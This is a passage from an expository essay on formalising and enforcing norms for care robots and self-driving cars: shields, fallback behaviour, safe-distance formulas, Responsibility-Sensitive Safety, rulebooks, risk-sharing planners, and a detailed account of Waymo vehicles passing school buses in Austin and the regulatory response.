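The researchers demonstrated only S2 on the real humanoid, an ARI, and reported no measurements. ARI displayed an exercise and asked the user how he wanted to continue when the conditions for asking were met. The prototype doesn't yet handle time limits, so it can't keep to the one-minute rest in S2 or the five minutes in S5.

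Rules can change while the robot is running. Experts revise the text, a compiler can translate it into a new state machine, and the server loads this without any change to the rest of the software. De Sanctis and colleagues also let the team revise the rules in response to problems seen during operation. But the evaluation doesn't include a rule change while the robot is running. If somebody replaced S5 three minutes into the five allowed for waking a patient, the robot would need to keep the old deadline or set a new one. Otherwise, the nurse might never get the alert.

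### Walking into a trap one permitted step at a time

The normative supervisor checks only the next action, so it can approve a series of harmless steps that leads to a position where every option breaks a norm. Suppose a robot is taking towels down a narrow corridor to a man's bedroom. It must not enter while he is dressing, block anyone's way or bump into people. He is dressing, but the corridor is empty, so the supervisor lets the robot drive up to his door and wait there. Then a woman with a walking frame enters the corridor behind it. The robot will now block her if it stays, enter while the man is dressing if it goes forward, or hit her frame if it backs out.

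If she uses the corridor once an hour on average and the robot waits at the door for two minutes, the chance of this happening is about 3% per delivery. With one delivery each morning, it would happen about once a month.

A *shield* prevents this by working backwards from the violations. (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed shields for learning agents in 2018.) Given a model of which states can follow which, the computation goes like this:

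1. Mark every state in which the robot is breaking a norm.
2. Mark the state where the robot is trapped between the door and the woman, because every action there leads to a marked state.
3. Mark the state where the robot is alone in the corridor while the man is dressing. Whether it waits or turns back, she might come in behind it.
4. Leave the lounge unmarked, because the robot can safely wait there.

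In general, let W₀ be the set of all states without a violation. Then

Wₙ₊₁ = the states in Wₙ with at least one action whose every possible result is also in Wₙ.

The computer repeats this until the set stops shrinking. During operation, the shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the robot inside the final set. In this example, the shield keeps the robot in the lounge until the man has dressed, so the towels arrive a few minutes late.

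The guarantee depends on the model. If the woman moved in last week and nobody has added her to the model, the corridor looks safe and the shield lets the robot in. A model that assumes somebody could step in front of the robot anywhere, at any time, is too cautious. Even the lounge then counts as unsafe and the shield permits no action, as happened when a planner had to rule out all risk of harm. A probabilistic shield could block only actions with, say, more than a 1% chance of leading to a violation. It would stop the morning delivery but allow one at night, when the woman might use the corridor only once in ten hours.

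A constrained planner needs the same sort of model as a shield, but uses it to choose the whole policy. A shield only limits a policy that comes from somewhere else, so designers can retrain the robot and keep the shield. Either model can become too large to compute once it records promises and consents.

Methods that need less computation look ahead less reliably. Winfield's engine simulates ten seconds ahead, but only with the people the robot currently perceives, so its simulation would leave out the woman. Neufeld's "cautious" Pac-Man has a norm against entering parts of the maze where he could be forced to eat a ghost. This norm works like a hand-specified shield, and it can make the game hard or impossible to win.

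A care robot would probably need both a shield and a supervisor that can choose the least bad action. The shield would handle traps that its designers can predict in a building they know. The supervisor would be needed when something happens outside the model and every option is bad, because the shield has no way to rank bad options.

### When the robot shouldn't just stop

An enforcer can also crash, lose its connection or find no acceptable action, and designers have to decide what the robot does then. Factory machines usually stop. The military governor had a similarly simple default, since the robot didn't fire without permission. But in Winfield's example, the person dies if the robot stands still, even though the robot itself is safe.

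The designs also fail differently. If a robot can act only on a list of permitted actions from its supervisor, it freezes when the list stops coming. SLEEC@run.time adds tasks to a robot that otherwise follows its own plan, so if the connection drops, the robot presumably carries on without its ethical rules. Neither is right for every activity:

| When the enforcer fails, the robot is | If it stops at once | A better fallback |
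|---|---|---|
| waiting in the lounge | nothing happens | stay there |
| carrying hot soup | someone may walk into it | put the soup on the nearest clear surface |
| helping a man to stand | he may fall | hold him steady and call for staff |
| in a doorway during a fire alarm | it blocks the way out | move clear of the door |
| waiting for an answer after a fall | nobody calls for help | make the call |

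The robot has to store these fallbacks where it can use them without the enforcer. Designers also need to check the fallbacks against the norms, because one such as "return to the charger" could take the robot through a room where someone is undressing.

The robot also needs a way to notice the failure. The enforcer could send it a short signal several times a second, and the robot could switch to its fallback if no signal arrives within a set time limit. In the 750 test cases with the nine rehabilitation rules, the enforcer's slowest step took 297 milliseconds. A limit of 100 milliseconds would therefore sometimes treat a slow answer as a failure, while a limit of one second would have allowed for every delay measured. A much larger rule set or a poor Wi-Fi connection might need a longer limit. If a robot is holding someone upright and its fallback is to let go, a false alarm can be as dangerous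 as a real failure.

A simple separate timer would be a safer way to ensure a call after a fall than relying on the main software. It would start when the robot detects a fall and call for help after four minutes unless the robot cancels it, either because it has already called or because a responsive user has refused. If the main software crashed during those four minutes, the timer would still call. It would need its own battery and mobile connection, since a power cut could shut down both the enforcer and the home's router.

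## Traffic law as a test of formal norms

Compliance is easier to measure on roads than in households, where most norms are unwritten and nobody counts how often people break them. Roads have had written rules for more than a century, and self-driving cars record what they do with cameras, radar and laser scanners. They also drive far enough for rare faults to show. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, cars run by Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were adding about two million a week that October. At that pace, a mistake that happens once in a million miles happens about twice a week across the fleet.

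### Safe distance, from statute to formula

German road traffic regulations tell drivers to stay far enough back that they can, as a rule, stop behind the vehicle in front even if it brakes suddenly. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues turned this and other motorway rules into temporal logic in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), and used court decisions and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic to fill in what the regulations leave vague. In words, their distance rule is

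*always (a vehicle is ahead in the same lane and has not just cut in → the gap exceeds the safe distance).*

The safe distance comes from comparing where the two vehicles would stop. If the car drives at speed v, reacts after time t and brakes at rate b, and the vehicle in front drives at speed u and brakes at rate B, then

d = vt + v²/(2b) − u²/(2B).

If a car and the van ahead of it both brake at 8 m/s², and the car's reaction time is one second, a car at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s) behind a van at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) needs a gap of 36.1 + 81.5 − 48.2 = 69.4 metres. If both drive at 130 km/h, their braking distances cancel and 36 metres are enough.

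The exception for cutting in exists so that a driver isn't at fault the moment another car moves into the gap. Suppose the exception lasts three seconds and a car pulls in 15 metres ahead at the same 130 km/h. If the car ahead keeps its speed, the car behind can restore the safe distance in that time by braking at about 1.1 m/s². After three seconds the gap has grown from 15 metres to 20, and the safe distance has fallen from 36 metres to 19 because the car behind is now slower. The exception therefore doesn't force the driver to brake hard, which would fall under another German rule that forbids sudden braking without a compelling reason.

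The reaction time causes more trouble, because the regulations don't specify one. A computer might react in 0.3 seconds, which gives a following distance of 11 metres at 130 km/h under the formula. That arguably satisfies the text of the law, since the car could still stop. But German police start fining drivers at that speed when the gap falls below about 32 metres, and a person who follows at 11 metres can lose their licence for a time. The driver in front would also find it frightening, even if the computer could stop in time.

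Maierhofer and colleagues checked their rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles in real traffic. Any count of human violations from such a check is hard to interpret without knowing the reaction time the formula assumes, because the count depends heavily on it. A driver who follows at 25 metres at 130 km/h breaks the rule if the formula assumes a one-second reaction but complies if it assumes 0.3 seconds.

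Newer systems use the formula while the car is planning. In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model helps choose the manoeuvre, and a separate step verifies it against the formal traffic rule. The rules are not in the model's prompt, where it might misread them. This approach is the opposite of giving a robot a constitution in plain English, and it seems the better choice wherever a formula exists.

Much of traffic law had not been formalised when *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) surveyed the field. It found no comprehensive formal rule set, and researchers had given more attention to motorway rules such as distance keeping than to merging in turn. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) found only one earlier work that covered junctions.

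Some traffic laws are harder to formalise than safe distance. *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques* (Ashton, 2020) sorts laws by what a formal language would have to express. A speed limit concerns only the present state. Careless driving, an offence in the UK, concerns a course of conduct, so the language must express time. Laws against causing a result also require it to express causation, and often probability, because liability often depends on what was foreseeable. For murder it must express intent, and Ashton knew of no suitable extension of temporal logic for that. Safe distance is therefore among the easier rules to formalise, though two careful teams can still disagree about it by a factor of three.

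### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, engineers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that makes explicit what each driver may assume about the others. It has five principles: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see, and avoid a crash if you can without causing another.

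For the first principle, RSS assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as it plausibly can (B), while the car behind accelerates (at a) for its whole reaction time t and then brakes only moderately (at b). The minimum gap is

d = vt + at²/2 + (v + at)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Let both cars drive at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), with t = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The car behind covers 8.7 metres before it brakes, by which time it is doing 18.2 m/s, and it needs another 41.3 metres to stop. The car in front stops in 17.4 metres. The gap must therefore be 8.7 + 41.3 − 17.4 = 32.6 metres.

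UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, contains a distance rule of its own, a minimum gap in seconds that grows with speed. At 60 km/h, the standards compare as follows:

| Standard | Assumptions | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| German rule, quick computer | equal braking, reaction 0.3 s | 5 m |
| German rule, human driver | equal braking, reaction 1 s | 17 m |
| UN Regulation 157 | 1.6 s at this speed | 27 m |
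| RSS | the figures above | 33 m |

All four are precise, and a car that exactly meets one may break another. Most of the RSS distance comes from assuming that the car behind brakes half as hard as the car in front. If both brake at 8 m/s², the distance shrinks to 12 metres. The industry standard IEEE 2846 lists the assumptions a safety model must make but doesn't set their values, so a company or a regulator still has to choose them.

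When the gap is too small, RSS prescribes a *proper response*, in which the car accelerates at no more than *a* during the reaction time and then brakes at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. If every car did this and the assumptions held, no car would run into another. A car that does this when others don't can still be in a crash, but under the model it is never to blame.

The second guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the model itself defines blame. A court might think a car should have slowed for a child wobbling on a bicycle, even though every distance was legal. The guarantee also fails if the car in front hits a fallen tree and stops far faster than B allows. RSS is probably most useful for making such assumptions visible, so people can argue about a braking rate before a crash.

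*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses the same distance to help engineers find dangerous moments in recorded traffic. It notes that traffic rules mostly need "always", while descriptions of a disturbance mostly need "eventually" and "until".

### Crossing a solid line

A distance rule doesn't specify what to do when two rules conflict. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues address this in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). In a *rulebook*, each rule scores every possible course of events by how badly it violates the rule, and some rules have priority over others. The order can be partial, so two rules may be unranked relative to each other. One course of events, x, is at least as good as another, y, if, for every rule on which x does worse, x does better on some rule with higher priority.

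Suppose a lorry has broken down in a lane bounded by a solid line. No traffic is coming, and a recovery truck will take 20 minutes.

| Option | Short of one metre from the lorry driver | Over the solid line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 0 | 0 | 20 minutes |
| squeeze past | 0.6 m | 0 | 0 |
| cross the line | 0 | 0.8 m | 0 |

If clearance and the line both rank above delay, the car waits 20 minutes. If the designers don't rank the line against delay, the planner may either wait or cross. If they rank clearance first, then delay, then the line, the car crosses, which is what most people would want. But it will also cross to pass a bus that is about to pull away, even to save one second, which is the usual drawback of a strict order.

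The designers can fix this by making the delay rule count, for example, only time spent behind a stationary vehicle after the first 30 seconds. British law has a similar exception, which lets a driver cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle if this is necessary and safe. A rule against collisions, ranked above all the others, would keep the car in its lane while traffic is oncoming.

Leaving rules unranked helps a company that sells cars in several countries. It can fix the priorities that hold everywhere and let each country add the rest. Adding a priority can settle an open comparison but never reverse a settled one, so the common part doesn't have to be approved again. However, until someone adds the missing priority, two cars with the same rulebook can respond differently to the same lorry.

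### Sharing out the risk

Traffic law permits many ways of handling the same situation. A car overtaking a cyclist while another vehicle approaches can choose its position in the lane almost to the centimetre, and each choice shifts some risk from one person to another. The planner in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023) calculates the risk to each person involved for each possible path, as the probability of a collision times the harm it would do. It combines five principles: keep total risk low, protect whoever could be hurt worst, keep risks equal, take account of who is responsible for the danger, and never exceed a maximum acceptable risk.

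With invented figures, in serious injuries per million overtakings, two paths might look like this:

| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Total | Sum of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to the cyclist | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 | 14 |
| wide | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 2 |

A planner that only minimises total risk passes close to the cyclist. One that also penalises differences in risk between each pair of people takes the wide path once the weight on those differences exceeds 1/12. With a large enough weight, it would choose a third path on which everyone has a risk of 5, although all three people are worse off there than on the wide path, so equality needs to be one principle among several. Staying behind the cyclist might be safest for everybody but would take longer, so the planner also needs a rule for how much added risk is acceptable per minute saved.

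Geisslinger and colleagues tested the principles in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. Simulation is the right place to compare weights, because nobody could test unfair ones on real cyclists. But it can't show that the risk estimates are right, and a planner that underestimates the harm to cyclists will be unfair to them however well it balances those estimates.

This kind of work grew partly out of dissatisfaction with the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it to kill one. Philosophers and psychologists adapted the problem to self-driving cars that must hit one pedestrian or another. Nyholm and Smids (2016) objected that the comparison fails in three ways. Companies and regulators choose a car's behaviour in advance, after long discussion, while one person must decide about the tram in a second. The trolley problem also sets aside legal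 and moral responsibility, which matter on the road. Finally, a car must act on probabilities, while the tram's victims are certain to die. Himmelreich (2018) added that the important choices are mundane, such as how fast to approach a crossing.

Keeling (2020) replied that simplified dilemmas work like experiments because they isolate one moral factor at a time. This seems right for some questions. A dilemma can help clarify whether the worst-off person should count for more than the total, and the weight of 1/12 above depends on the answer. But a dilemma in which somebody must die can't help anyone decide how much risk to accept on ordinary streets, where the best documented failure of a self-driving fleet to follow a norm took place.

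### School buses in Austin

In Texas, as elsewhere in the United States, drivers must stop and remain stopped for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The rule is clear, with a visible trigger and hardly any exceptions. Cameras on Austin school district buses recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between the start of the school year on 19 August and 14 November 2025, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

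Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that stop them from impeding priority vehicles, including buses. On 20 August, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove past the flashing lights to clear the path.

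The cars had two norms, *stay stopped for a school bus* and *don't impede a priority vehicle*, and the second could override the first. Both had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. The August update changed how often the software judged that a car was impeding something, and that was enough to expose the conflict, even though nobody had changed a norm or a priority. A rulebook with the two norms in the right order would have prevented the behaviour, provided somebody had thought to compare them.

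NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report about a car in Atlanta. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and between 5 and 17 November the company sent a correction to all 3,067 affected cars. On 5 November it wrote to the school district about the update. Five of the 19 violations came after that letter, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those cars may not yet have received the correction.

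That can't explain the next case. On 1 December, a Waymo car passed a bus that had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute, the district told Fox Business (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*). Waymo filed its recall on 10 December, and the recall required no further work because every car already had the new software.

### The wrong answer from Michigan

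On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus picking up children on the other side of the road. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs what happened. The car was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, one of them by following the Waymo car.

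This failure was unrelated to the November correction, which had put the two norms in the right order. A car can apply the rule about school buses only if it identifies the bus. This car could not do so with confidence, so it referred the question to a person, as designers usually recommend, and the person answered wrongly. A school bus seldom stops for more than a minute or two, so the car could have waited regardless of the answer. Designers could also require a second check before a car drives away from a bus that its cameras have partly recognised.

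By then the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another on 25 March. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet determined a probable cause.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to assess whether Waymo's correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

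Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the correction, which establishes that it didn't end the violations but is weak evidence of their rate. The faulty release was widespread for about nine weeks before the correction was complete, and the following year had perhaps 35 weeks of school. If NHTSA counted incidents over that whole year, the weekly number could have fallen by 70% and most would still have come afterwards. The Austin figures do suggest a fall, from 19 incidents in the first twelve weeks or so to 5 in the next nine, which included the Christmas holidays. NHTSA's filing keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders can't work out the rate for the fleet.

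### Repairing a norm in three thousand cars

Waymo updated every affected car in twelve days, far faster than any garage could. The same update system had spread the fault to the whole fleet a few weeks earlier. A mistake about the school bus rule in shared software puts buses on every route at risk at the same time, whereas a human driver who misunderstands the rule breaks it in only one car.

Compliance with traffic law is measured by counting violations, and repairing one fault may not prevent all of them. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault in the recall. The district had documented 19 violations over roughly the same period, so several of those may have had another cause or never led to a citation. To judge a claim that a company has fixed "the school bus problem", readers need to know how many of the known violations the fix would have prevented.

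The case also shows the value of a monitor that the operator doesn't control. Waymo detected some events through its own field monitoring, but a car that doesn't recognise a bus can't reliably log that it passed one. The cameras on the buses didn't depend on the car recognising the bus, and they kept recording violations after the company had announced the correction. A fleet can also test a repair much faster than the single care robot, which would need eight years without a violation to support a claim about its daily risk. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so the fleet would complete a comparable number of trials in weeks at most, but the test works only if somebody notices every violation.

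While the engineers worked, the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were being picked up and dropped off. NHTSA emailed Waymo on 24 November to ask whether it had done so (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused the district's request. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to suspend service when it has proof that its software is breaking a road rule, and points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars. Pausing service for a few hours on school days is a crude way to enforce the rule, but it works even before anyone understands the cause of the violations.

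Waymo's defence is that its cars behave better around school buses than people do. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports the company's claim that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. Comparing that total with Waymo's requires knowing how many cars were on the road. Suppose, using invented figures, that there were a million private cars in the area and 200 robotaxis. The private cars would commit one violation a year for every 100 cars, while the robotaxis' 24 violations in five months would equal about 29 a year for every 100. Even if each robotaxi drove five times as far as a private car, the fleet would be doing nearly six times worse. Violations per encounter with a school bus would be a better measure than violations per car. The number of violations may also overstate the danger,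 because the cars can still brake for a child they detect while passing, and nobody was hurt in either the company's or the district's account of these incidents.

### Who answers for the car

Legal tests for automated driving mostly compare the machine with a good human driver, but they differ in how they treat individual violations.

| | What the law asks of the driving | Who answers for a violation |
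|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | as safe as careful and competent human drivers, with few traffic infractions | the authorised company, or a licensed operator if nobody in the car is in charge |
| United States | no general federal driving test; no defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk; state traffic law | depends on the state, usually a company |
| UN Regulation 157 | obey local traffic rules; cause no collision that is foreseeable and preventable | left to national law |

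Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car drives itself "legally" if it does so with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Act thus writes into law the kind of tolerance that planners use, and ministers or regulators will have to decide what "acceptably low" means. While the car drives itself, a person in the driving seat is not liable for how it drives. The regulator can instead fine the company behind the car, demand changes or suspend its authorisation. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

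In the United States, companies certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA intervenes when it suspects a defect. States write the traffic rules. Since 2017, Texas has treated the owner of an automated driving system as its operator under traffic law. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. Many penalties still assume a human driver. Clint Crowe, a Georgia legislator who co-sponsored tougher penalties for passing school buses, pointed out in Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* that most traffic offences lead to a fine or a suspended licence, and these cars have no driver whose licence a court could suspend.

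Many countries have adopted UN vehicle rules, but the United States has not, and manufacturers there certify their own vehicles. UN Regulation 157 uses a competent and careful human driver as a model for deciding which collisions a system should have prevented. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation that covers automated driving more generally.

A standard based on a careful driver helps in judging skill, such as braking for a cyclist, but it is less clear what it implies for a rule like the one against passing a stopped school bus. Careful drivers occasionally break that rule by mistake, and a court treats each mistake separately. A fleet's mistakes share a cause, so a regulator can reasonably ask for more than a low average rate of mistakes, for example that the same fault doesn't recur after the company has reported it fixed.

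In Austin, the district mails each citation to the registered owner, which for these cars is Waymo LLC. Waymo therefore pays for the violation involving the bus on 12 January, whether the mistake was in the software or in the answer from Michigan. Preventing another violation depends on knowing which it was, but a traffic ticket has no place to record that.
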